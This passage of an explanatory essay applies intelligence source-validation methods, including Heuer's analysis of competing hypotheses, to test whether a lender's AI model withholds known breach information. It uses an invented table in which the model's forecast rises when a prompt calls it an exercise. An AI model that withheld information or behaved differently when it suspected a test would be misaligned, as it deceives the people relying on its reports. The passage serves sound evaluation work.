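Case officers also ask agents questions whose answers the service already knows. An agent under hostile control can pass this test by telling the truth whenever the controllers guess that the answer is no longer secret. A language model that reports whatever people would believe passes the same way, as in the example of the diamond and the faked video. The lender should therefore test the system on facts that the lender appears not to know. It could place a genuine breach notice in an old borrower's file, keep its own copy elsewhere, and ask the system to summarise the risks. Unlike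 a case officer, the lender can repeat this hundreds of times in new sessions, where the system won't remember the earlier questions, though it may still recognise a test.

Other parts of source validation hardly transfer to AI models. Services study an agent's debts, family and grievances, and the former researcher at ICGS cites Marwan's never having taken a polygraph test as a reason to doubt him. A model has no private life to investigate, and probes of its internal states can't yet reliably detect whether it is withholding a forecast. The lender also has to repeat its checks whenever the developer retrains the model.

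### Comparing the explanations side by side

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. He described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis and all the important evidence, including things that should have happened but didn't. The analyst then takes one piece of evidence at a time and marks whether it fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Heuer's example is a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. The best hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the most in its favour. Finally, the analyst asks which items the conclusion depends on and what future evidence would change it.

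The table applies this to invented results for the supplier.

| Evidence | Bad luck | Failed search | Note overlooked or not understood | Habit of staying near the usual rate | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier missed the payment | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The note was in the prompt | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Stating the breach and its consequence barely moves the forecast | Fits | Against | Against | Fits | Fits |
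| The same statements raise similar borrowers' forecasts to 30% | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits |
| The forecast rises to 28% when the prompt calls it an exercise | Against | Against | Fits | Against | Fits |

The exercise result is the most important evidence, because bad luck would explain the rest just as well as withholding does. The lender should repeat the exercise before relying on the result, since an unnoticed change in the wording could have caused it.

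Nothing in the table counts against withholding, but this is partly because the hypothesis is so flexible. A system that hides things might do almost anything under test, just as the double-agent theory can explain everything Marwan did. Heuer also warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing deception merely because analysts haven't found evidence of it, since good deception leaves little.

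The marks also treat strong and weak evidence alike, which likelihood ratios would not. When Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the method on intelligence analysts, those who had learned and used it were slightly less accurate than those who hadn't. Averaging several analysts' judgements improved accuracy substantially. The lender can still use the table to plan its next rerun, as long as it writes down beforehand which result would count against withholding. For example, the live experiment names either the credit committee or an internal analyst as the reader. If the average forecasts for borrowers who have broken loan conditions are the same for both readers, that should count against any theory that the system hides breaches from the committee.
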